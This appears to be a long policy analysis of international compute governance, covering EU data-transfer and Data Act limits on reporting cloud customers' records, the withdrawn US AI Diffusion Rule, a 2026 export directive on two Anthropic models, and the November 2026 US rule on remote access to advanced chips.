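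President Biden responded with an executive order that limited intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The Commission adopted the new framework in July 2023, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld it in September 2025. *EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US* (Armangau, 2025) reports that the court dismissed a complaint by the French politician Philippe Latombe about disproportionate data collection and inadequate safeguards. The court assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, so its judgment offers little reassurance about later changes in Washington.

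One such change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make when they join the framework. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling removed the independent oversight EU law requires, and counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. In July, the EDPB asked the Commission for a review.

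The framework remains in force. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, that Latombe's appeal was pending, and that Schrems's lawyers had been drafting a new challenge. A Commission official said that *Slaughter* mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

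That distinction is fair but helps little with compute records, where government access is the whole issue. noyb's objection to the review court matters more here. The court is part of the executive branch, and its independence rests on an order that any president can change. A provider can rely on the framework today, but it would be a weak basis for a permanent reporting scheme.

### Article 32 of the Data Act

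The GDPR does not protect information about companies as such. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, partly fills this gap for cloud services. According to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), the Act's definition of a data processing service includes rented infrastructure. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 32 of the Act requires providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or member state law.

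As in the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if a treaty supports it. Without a treaty, a provider whose compliance would risk such a conflict may disclose the data only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

- It requires the order to be specific and to explain its reasons and proportionality.
- A court can review the provider's objection.
- That court has the power to take into account the interests that EU or national law protects.

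The provider may ask a national authority whether these conditions are met, particularly if the order may involve trade secrets. It must ask if it believes the order could affect national security or defence. It may refuse the order if the authority finds the conditions are not met, or does not reply within a month. If disclosure is lawful, the provider must give the minimum permissible amount of data and tell the customer beforehand, except where secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

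The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecommunications and energy regulator, explains in *International governmental access to data* that the authority's opinion is binding on whether national security is affected, but not on the three conditions. The EU is revising the Data Act as part of its "Digital Omnibus". Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a compromise text that was still under negotiation in July 2026.

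### An American order for a French developer's records

Suppose a French developer rents 38,000 H100 chips for 90 days from 1 March. The chips are in a data centre near Marseille that belongs to the French subsidiary of an American cloud company. The rental comes to about 82 million chip-hours (38,000 × 24 × 90), or roughly 10^26 operations. The US government orders the provider to report the developer's identity, beneficial owners, chip-hours and training dates.

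| Item | Type of information | Main EU rule | Most promising lawful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's identity | Non-personal; its link to the job may be secret | Data Act, Article 32 | Developer's permission, or a specific court order |
| Beneficial owners | Personal data | GDPR, Article 6 and Chapter V; Article 48 if the order goes to the subsidiary | French authorities, under a treaty |
| Chip-hours | Non-personal, probably a trade secret | Data Act, Article 32 | Developer's permission, or a specific court order |
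| Training dates | Non-personal, probably a trade secret until release | Data Act, Article 32 | The same, or a report after release |

**Identity.** The company's name is not personal data unless it contains a person's name. Anyone can find the company in the French business register, so the sensitive information is that it is training something very large in Marseille. The name of the employee who manages the account is personal data, but the provider could leave it out because American officials do not need it to identify the company.

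Beneficial owners are natural persons, so their names and shareholdings are personal data even if a newspaper has published them. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to registers of beneficial owners, calling such access a serious interference with privacy.

If the order goes to the French subsidiary, Article 48 applies. The order would be unenforceable in France because the mutual legal assistance agreement between the EU and the United States covers crime, not AI oversight. If the order goes to the American parent, the Data Privacy Framework may allow the transfer, but the subsidiary still needs a legal basis under Article 6. Fear of American penalties would be a weak basis, since the EDPB has concluded, about certain law enforcement requests, that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding sanctions.

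Replacing the names with codes would probably not solve the problem. The GDPR treats coded data as personal if someone can reasonably link it back to a person. The Digital Omnibus may change the definition, but EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, reports that the Council of the EU wants to keep protecting coded data when the recipient might be able to re-identify the person. A government trying to find out who owns a company would be such a recipient.

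The safest route is for the French government to collect the owners' names under French law and send them to the US government under a new agreement. The European Data Protection Board would expect that agreement to include enforceable rights for the people concerned, limits on sharing the data further, and independent supervision.

A company-wide total of chip-hours describes no particular person, although a breakdown by engineer would. The total is probably a trade secret if the developer has kept it confidential. EU trade secrets law allows disclosures that EU or member state law requires or permits, but an American order does not meet that test. If complying would break that law, the provider must apply the three conditions in Article 32.

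Whether a foreign demand conflicts with EU or French law may depend on the cloud contract. If the contract lets the provider disclose information whenever "applicable law" requires, the provider can argue that there is no conflict because the developer agreed to the disclosure. A careful developer would limit "applicable law" to EU and French law. France also has a separate blocking statute, the law at issue in *Aérospatiale*, which the developer cannot waive. It forbids people to give foreign authorities economic or technical information for use as evidence, except through treaty channels.

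An American court order about this one developer would probably meet the three conditions. It would be specific, the provider could object before a judge, and comity would allow the judge to consider European law. A standing duty like the one in the 2024 proposal would be much less likely to meet them, because it would apply without a judge first deciding whether a particular report was justified. The provider might argue that a general regulation is not a "decision" and so falls outside the three conditions, but it would still have the broader duty to prevent access that conflicts with EU law.

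The deadlines conflict too. The 2024 draft gave providers 15 days to report a training run, while a European authority has a month to give its opinion. A provider that waited for the opinion could miss the American deadline by two weeks.

The same rules apply to training dates, but the dates are worth much less to competitors once the model is on sale, and the developer may have published them itself by then. A regulator could therefore avoid most of the trade secret problem by waiting until release to check compliance, unless it wants to intervene during training.

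Article 32 also has a large gap, because it protects only data held in the EU. If the provider's billing system routinely copies usage figures to Virginia, the US government can order the American parent to produce that copy, and the developer would have to rely on its contract rather than the Data Act for protection. European governments could respond by requiring providers to keep such records in Europe. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, opposes basing cloud policy on location requirements and prefers to judge providers by security measures that customers can verify. Location rules would not be enough here, since the CLOUD Act reaches any data the American parent controls, but they would bring the records under Article 32 and give the provider a legal reason to object.

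### Chinese and American limits on disclosure

China's restrictions are broader and leave more to the government's discretion. Article 36 of its Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (2021) applies a similar rule to personal information. The Data Security Law covers data of every kind, so it applies to chip-hours whether or not they are personal data or a trade secret. The Chinese term for law enforcement usually includes administrative regulators as well as police, so the ban could well cover giving data to a foreign AI regulator. Fines under the Data Security Law go up to 5 million yuan, and the authorities can close the business.

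If the French developer had trained its model in Shanghai, the provider would have needed the Chinese government's approval to report any of the four items to the US or French government. Article 32 sets out when a European provider may disclose records without asking anyone. Article 36 contains no such conditions and sets no deadline for approval.

American courts have overridden Chinese objections to producing records. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through mutual legal assistance. Each faced a fine of $50,000 a day. These orders predate the 2021 laws, but they suggest that a provider operating in both countries cannot expect an American court to excuse it from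 producing records because Chinese law forbids it.

The ban covers only data stored in China. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia leaves usage records there, although documents about its owners may still be in China.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving foreign governments the contents of communications unless an executive agreement applies, but it does not bar them from handing over other customer records, such as the number of chip-hours used. It would therefore be easier for France to obtain an American developer's usage figures under this law than for the United States to obtain a French developer's under EU law.

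### Whether oversight would become intelligence gathering

Some governments fear that the United States would use oversight reports for spying. The Schrems rulings support this fear, since the EU's highest court found twice that US law did not adequately protect Europeans' data from surveillance. In 2024, Congress expanded the set of companies that intelligence agencies could compel to assist with one of the programmes at issue in those rulings. It now includes some companies that merely have access to communications equipment.

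The reports would be useful to an intelligence service. In the French example, they would reveal how much a leading European company was spending on its next model, roughly when the model would be finished, who controlled the company, and which data centre to break into to steal the finished model. Officials might also use the information in trade negotiations or pass it to American competitors. France would find it hard to enforce a rule against such uses, because it could rarely find out how another government had used a report.

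Supporters of oversight reply that the reports can be very narrow, since a provider's usage records show the size of a job but not its code or training data. Heim and colleagues accept that an international scheme will last only if it addresses other governments' concerns, and warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to public bodies. They suggest industry-led, privacy-preserving standards as one way to build trust.

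Limiting reports to metadata does much to address the fear that they would expose a model's design, but less to address the fear of economic espionage, because the metadata in this example, chip-hours and dates, are also the trade secrets. The limit helps most if governments also reduce the detail, for instance by confirming that a run has passed 10^26 operations without giving the total, or by withholding the data centre's location.

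A treaty could limit how governments use the reports, possibly modeled on the conditions for CLOUD Act agreements. Those conditions require the foreign government to delete or seal irrelevant material, restrict access to trained staff, and accept periodic reviews by the United States. But Congress wrote them to protect Americans, and the statute does not impose the same limits on American orders. Britain negotiated a term that bars the United States from using their agreement to target people in the United Kingdom. France would need similar terms, along with the right to inspect how American agencies had used the reports and to stop sending them if it found abuse.

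## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and why it was withdrawn

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to impose security conditions on AI computing around the world without negotiating a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a US licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and limited how many chips most countries could have. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

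### Three groups of countries

The United States already required licences to send advanced chips to China and some other countries. The bureau extended the requirement to the whole world partly because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. The rule applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but under its "foreign direct product rule" the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The Diffusion Rule extended that claim to advanced chips sent anywhere in the world.

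A buyer's obligations depended on where it was located and where it, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could buy chips in those countries without a licence. The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group. It also had to promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations, unless the bureau allowed it.

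The bureau kept the existing strict controls on China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, and would normally refuse a licence. Every other country fell into a middle group, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

### What Poland could have bought

Poland shows how the middle group's limits worked. The table converts them from TPP into H100s.

| Route into Poland | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
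|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if Poland gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One "national" validated operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One "national" validated operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A Polish university that wanted 1,000 H100s could have bought them without a licence, as long as it certified that it was under the yearly limit and the exporter notified the bureau. A company that wanted 10,000 would have needed a licence, which the bureau would normally have granted while the national allocation lasted. Five such orders would have used up the allocation, and the bureau would then have refused further applications. Since the bureau would have counted chips as it licensed them, the US government would have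 decided which Polish companies got them. Newer, more powerful chips would have used up the allocation faster, so Poland could have had only 25,000 chips twice as powerful as the H100.

The bureau wanted large purchases to go through validated end users, which are data-centre operators that pass one detailed government review and can then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. A national validated end user could be from any country outside the embargoed group. Its chip limit applied per company and per country, rose every quarter until 2027, and did not count against the national allocation. By the end of 2025, a single validated company in Poland could have owned about 100,000 H100s, twice what the country could get through ordinary licences in three years.

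Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. They could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside this group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in Poland. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

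In return, operators accepted security conditions and gave the bureau a lot of information. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, both companies needed authorisation. Applicants had to disclose business with government or military bodies in embargoed countries. Universal operators had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre.

The national allocation therefore limited computing outside the American security system more than it limited computing in Poland. The bureau said that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify for validation.

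The rule was also meant to keep the middle group behind the frontier. It set the limits for national validated operators about 12 months behind the clusters that the most advanced models were expected to need. The ordinary allocation was less restrictive at first than it looks. If one company had bought all 50,000 H100s and run them together at 34% utilisation, it could have reached 10^26 operations in about 69 days. But the allocation was fixed until the end of 2027 while the frontier kept advancing, and the largest known data centre now has 30 times that capacity.

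### The control on model weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. The rule required a licence to export a model's weights if its developer had not published them and training had taken 10^26 operations or more. The bureau would normally refuse licences for recipients from outside the first group.

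This control also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. A French developer that trained such a model in France on NVIDIA chips would have needed American permission to give the weights to a Brazilian company, and would probably not have received it.

The bureau exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best published model. The second exemption would have loosened the control whenever someone released a better open model. The rule also placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Warsaw could have kept using the most advanced American models through an app or an API.

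### Conditions without a treaty

The Diffusion Rule used American control of the chip supply to pursue much the same aims as a treaty on frontier AI might. Such a treaty could set security standards for large data centres, determine where the largest clusters could be built, and keep chips from buyers that none of the parties trusted. The bureau hoped that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and strongest models would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. Most of the rule's conditions, though, concerned theft and diversion, not how developers tested their models.

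The rule's advantage over a treaty was speed. The bureau could apply the same conditions in more than a hundred countries at once, and a government that refused them would get fewer chips. But the United States accepted no obligations in return. The bureau planned to review the allocations every year with other American departments, and no foreign government had a vote. The closest the rule came to negotiation was the option of doubling a country's allocation in exchange for assurances. Because the rule favoured some countries over others, the United States would also have needed to invoke the security exception if another WTO member had challenged it.

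### Objections and replies

The rule placed ten EU members in the first group of countries and excluded the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, from that group. On the day the administration announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

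The buyer's certificate shows how the rule would have restricted trade within the EU's single market, where goods and services are supposed to move between members as freely as within one country. Without US government permission, a German cloud company could not have rented a Czech developer enough computing power to train a frontier model, or moved its own servers from Munich to a subsidiary in Prague.

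Companies worried that buyers in the middle group would turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries unsure of getting enough American chips would look elsewhere, and that China's AI industry would benefit. Microsoft had a commercial interest in selling more cloud services abroad, but some supporters of export controls shared the concern. Janet Egan, who had co-written the 2023 proposal for customer checks by cloud providers, warned in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. She noted that China was putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund.

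The bureau addressed some of this in its explanation of the rule. Small orders needed little more than a notice, validated operators could get far more chips than the ordinary allocation allowed, and people everywhere could still use the models. The bureau also argued that theft and diversion were a risk even in allied countries with good export controls, and that a single leak of a model's weights could be irreversible. These are reasonable arguments for security conditions on large data centres, but weaker ones for giving Poland and Germany different rules, since chips can move easily between them.

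Defenders could also reply that China had few chips to spare. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A country refused NVIDIA chips in 2025 would have had trouble finding as many comparable Chinese ones. This reply gets weaker over time, because a lasting cap would have left dozens of countries with unmet demand, giving Chinese manufacturers a reason to expand.

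Despite the criticism, Egan's alternative had much in common with the rule. Egan wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offer other partners computing power below the frontier, with safeguards. The main difference was that the United States would negotiate these terms with each important partner instead of publishing a list.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

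The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The protests were probably not the only cause, since the administration also wanted to sell more American AI abroad.

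The same month, the administration announced an agreement with the United Arab Emirates that, according to Egan, would let the country import 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year. Under the Diffusion Rule, ordinary licences would have allowed the Emirates about 50,000 H100s over three years. Even if the new chips were no more powerful than H100s, the agreement would allow ten times that amount every year.

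Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The department argued that it was only informing the public about how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued a year after the announcement, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was such a rule. GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until the department finished rescinding it.

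Exporters therefore faced requirements that were still law but that officials had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The bureau had said that a planned final rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the bureau sent this rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

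The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced licences for data centres serving Chinese companies. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. The United States gave up the caps, but Morrison Foerster points out that two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived. One is a licence exception for companies that make or store advanced chips, which protects supply chains. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips wherever they go.

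### The 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, while the published control on model weights was still law but unenforced, the Commerce Department imposed a much broader restriction on Anthropic. The company had to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that this included foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

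The apparent reason was the models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that an early version of its strongest model found serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and web browsers without human help.

The Diffusion Rule would have treated these models quite differently. It did not restrict access over the internet, exempted companies from 18 partner countries, and let foreign employees of American companies work with controlled weights. It also gave companies four months to prepare. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described the new controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

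The department soon authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The reversal restored access but gave foreign customers no assurance that the government would not restrict it again.

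Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, argue that the episode demonstrated a risk of depending on American AI that had previously been theoretical. They are mainly concerned about cyber defence. If the best models become important for protecting power grids or hospitals, a country that can lose access to them within days has a security problem. They concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems.

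In July 2025, well before the directive, Janet Egan wrote that close partners were increasingly sceptical of Washington's use of economic tools for security purposes. The Diffusion Rule had threatened future purchases of chips, but the directive gave partners a stronger reason for scepticism because it cut off services that people were already using.

An open-weight model is the obvious fallback, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own machines. But the strongest open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the strongest closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off some of the closed models'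 safeguards, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary customers. The tests also measured only attack, not defence.

### Whether governments built more of their own

Shocks like these plausibly lead governments to spend more on national computing, but the evidence is weak. Egan reported that even close allies were calling for AI computing from outside the United States, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe national capability as an emerging strategic imperative. Both sources show support for investment, but neither shows that governments have spent more.

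The Diffusion Rule provides little evidence of how countries respond to compute caps, because the United States never enforced it and no country ran out of its allocation. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, a few weeks after the rule came out, but the fund may not have been a response to the rule, since the EU had already chosen the first sites for its smaller "AI factories" in December 2024. The Emirati agreement planned a large expansion after the United States had dropped its caps, which suggests that countries expand their compute even without caps.

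The 2026 directive is a better test because users lost access. But it was in force for only a few weeks, and large data centres take much longer to fund and build. It would be good evidence if a government enlarged its existing plans after June 2026 and gave the loss of access as a reason.

Even a determined government would struggle to become independent. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They think smaller states can realistically control where models run, what data they use and who governs them, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend pooling capacity regionally and negotiating guarantees of access.

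A national data centre that buys its chips from NVIDIA still depends on American export policy for replacements and upgrades, and the United States has kept the jurisdiction to restrict chip exports again.

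## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

In November 2026, the US replaced the Diffusion Rule with a narrower one that requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, a company in Shanghai that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips could legally use them remotely in data centres in most other countries.

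### Renting instead of buying

US export law developed around goods and software that cross a border. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received only the results of its calculations, while the hardware stayed where it was. Renting computing power therefore remained legal after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and to Chinese companies everywhere in November 2023.

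Chinese companies rented access to chips on a large scale. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The telecommunications company Indosat had bought them in 32 server racks of 72 chips each. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was getting access to about 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips, through the Japanese provider Datasection. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) lists Alibaba and ByteDance among the other Chinese companies that data centres in Southeast Asia could legally supply.

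Smuggling was already illegal, but legal rentals may have made it harder to spot, since an operator with Chinese tenants had a plausible reason to order thousands of chips. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its subsidiary in Indonesia found server racks with the processors missing, which suggested that nobody had installed the chips at the site.

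### Steps towards the rule

The US government's first steps covered only part of the gap. In guidance from May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew that it would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The guidance did not affect ordinary commercial models.

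Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 law on export controls so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access to a controlled item much as it regulates a shipment. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, having passed an earlier version in 2024. The Senate does not appear to have approved it by early December, and it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January.

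Three days after the House vote, the administration made it easier for companies in China to buy some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for NVIDIA's H200, an upgraded H100 with more memory, and for comparable chips. The bureau would now decide case by case, on conditions that included the following:

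- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the computing power that the same product had supplied to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test every shipment, though it could test a sample of the chips.
- The recipient needed know-your-customer procedures to keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.
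- The applicant had to list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, along with remote users elsewhere whose ultimate parent companies had their headquarters there.
- A recipient that rented out the chips could not transfer the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

These conditions revived parts of the abandoned 2024 proposal, but required Chinese providers rather than American ones to identify their customers in return for chips. The bureau would have difficulty checking the lists, and China's Data Security Law could make it harder for American officials to see the underlying records.

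The policy also had odd results. A Chinese company could apply for H200s in Shanghai with some chance of approval, but the bureau still expected to refuse the same chips to the company's subsidiary in Singapore. That subsidiary could, however, rent B200s, which are more than twice as powerful, from a local data centre without a licence.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 restriction on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries into its own worldwide licence requirement. The administration then declined to enforce that requirement, and exporters asked whether the 2023 restriction still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did, but let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had. The guidance covered chips supplied to Chinese companies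 abroad and did not cover ordinary rental.

BIS released the rule a few days after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, having admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Shortly after the release, President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen this happen before. The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which applies immediately while the public comments on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

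### The new control on data centres

The main provision, § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The licence still concerns the hardware, so the bureau has not declared that renting out computing power is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services without overturning it entirely.

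The new control does not appear to cover remote access to chips inside the United States, because a chip installed in Virginia is not exported when a Chinese company rents it. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer, but only by requiring identity checks and reports.

The supplier must have "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. For example, a chip seller that hears its buyer has signed a large contract with Alibaba takes a risk by ignoring it.

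A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. The control also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of Tencent counts as Chinese because its parent is in Shenzhen, but the Shanghai office of an American company would not under this test. A start-up founded by Chinese engineers might also fall outside the control if it moved both its headquarters and its parent company to Singapore, although a move in name only would probably raise questions about who really controls the company.

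The threshold is 12 million units of TPP, added up across all the chips involved. It measures the capacity Chinese companies can use, not the operations they perform, so a provider can apply it from its contracts without examining the work. The bureau's explanation refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether all Chinese customers in one data centre count together. If they do, ten customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit, though each alone would be far below it.

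Splitting a contract between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Many cloud companies run their sites this way for reliability. The law firm suggests that these companies consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

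The control still applies after a chip is sold. Under US export rules, a new use or user within the same foreign country can count as a transfer. An operator that buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to ByteDance would therefore need its own licence, whether or not it took part in the original export. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this control does not, so it covers a server assembled abroad around a controlled American chip.

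Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The restrictions would apply to future supplies, probably because continuing an old service with chips the operator already owns may not involve a new export or transfer. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

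The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This exemption is the only part of the rule that requires the provider to know what the customer is doing. ByteDance, for example, runs recommendation systems for TikTok but also develops large language models, and it could use the same rented chips for both. The provider would have to trust ByteDance's description of its work, inspect the work or look for clues in how ByteDance uses the hardware. The exemption therefore creates a confidentiality problem that a simple capacity limit avoids.

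The bureau will review applications case by case, so the control is not a complete ban. The rules on sales are stricter, because the bureau presumes that it will refuse applications to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The export rules calculate TPP without sparsity. On that basis, NVIDIA's specifications give the following results for 8-bit numbers.

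| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 330 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 5,000 | 40,000 | 300 |

This is far below frontier scale. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. They would need about 15 months to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold for the largest models, and more than 12 years to reach 10^26.

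A company could still train a useful model just below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same TPP. That cluster would have been nearly three times the new limit. But 760 H100s could supply the same hours in about five months, so the limit would have delayed such a model without preventing it. The limit is much more restrictive for companies trying to match the newest models, which require many times more compute.

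The rule also limits the use of finished models, because it does not distinguish this from training. A company that serves millions of people may need thousands of chips, but it could divide its users among many unconnected data centres and stay under the limit in each. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, and connecting the sites closely enough for this could make them "linked".

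### The Indonesian contract under the new rule

INF Tech's arrangement in Indonesia would exceed the limit. The 32 racks contain 2,304 chips. If each chip has the TPP of a B200, the total is about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit. With the slightly faster chips in a GB200 rack, the total would be 92 million. INF Tech could use only four of the racks without a licence, because a fifth would exceed the limit with either chip.

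If the seller made the same sale today knowing about INF Tech's contract, it would need a licence under § 744.24, because INF Tech has its headquarters in Shanghai. If Indosat bought the racks for Indonesian customers and signed INF Tech a year later, Indosat would need the licence. If the service was already running when the rule appeared, Indosat would have to obtain a licence by 17 February. The licence would be required even though INF Tech had broken no law and its models were for commercial use, but the bureau could consider both facts when deciding whether to grant it.

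Datasection's 15,000 B200s have a total TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold. Tencent would have to spread them over at least 46 unlinked data centres to avoid the licence requirement, and the chips would then be of little use for training one large model.

### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list. The rule also restored older licence requirements for a longer list of countries, including several Gulf states.

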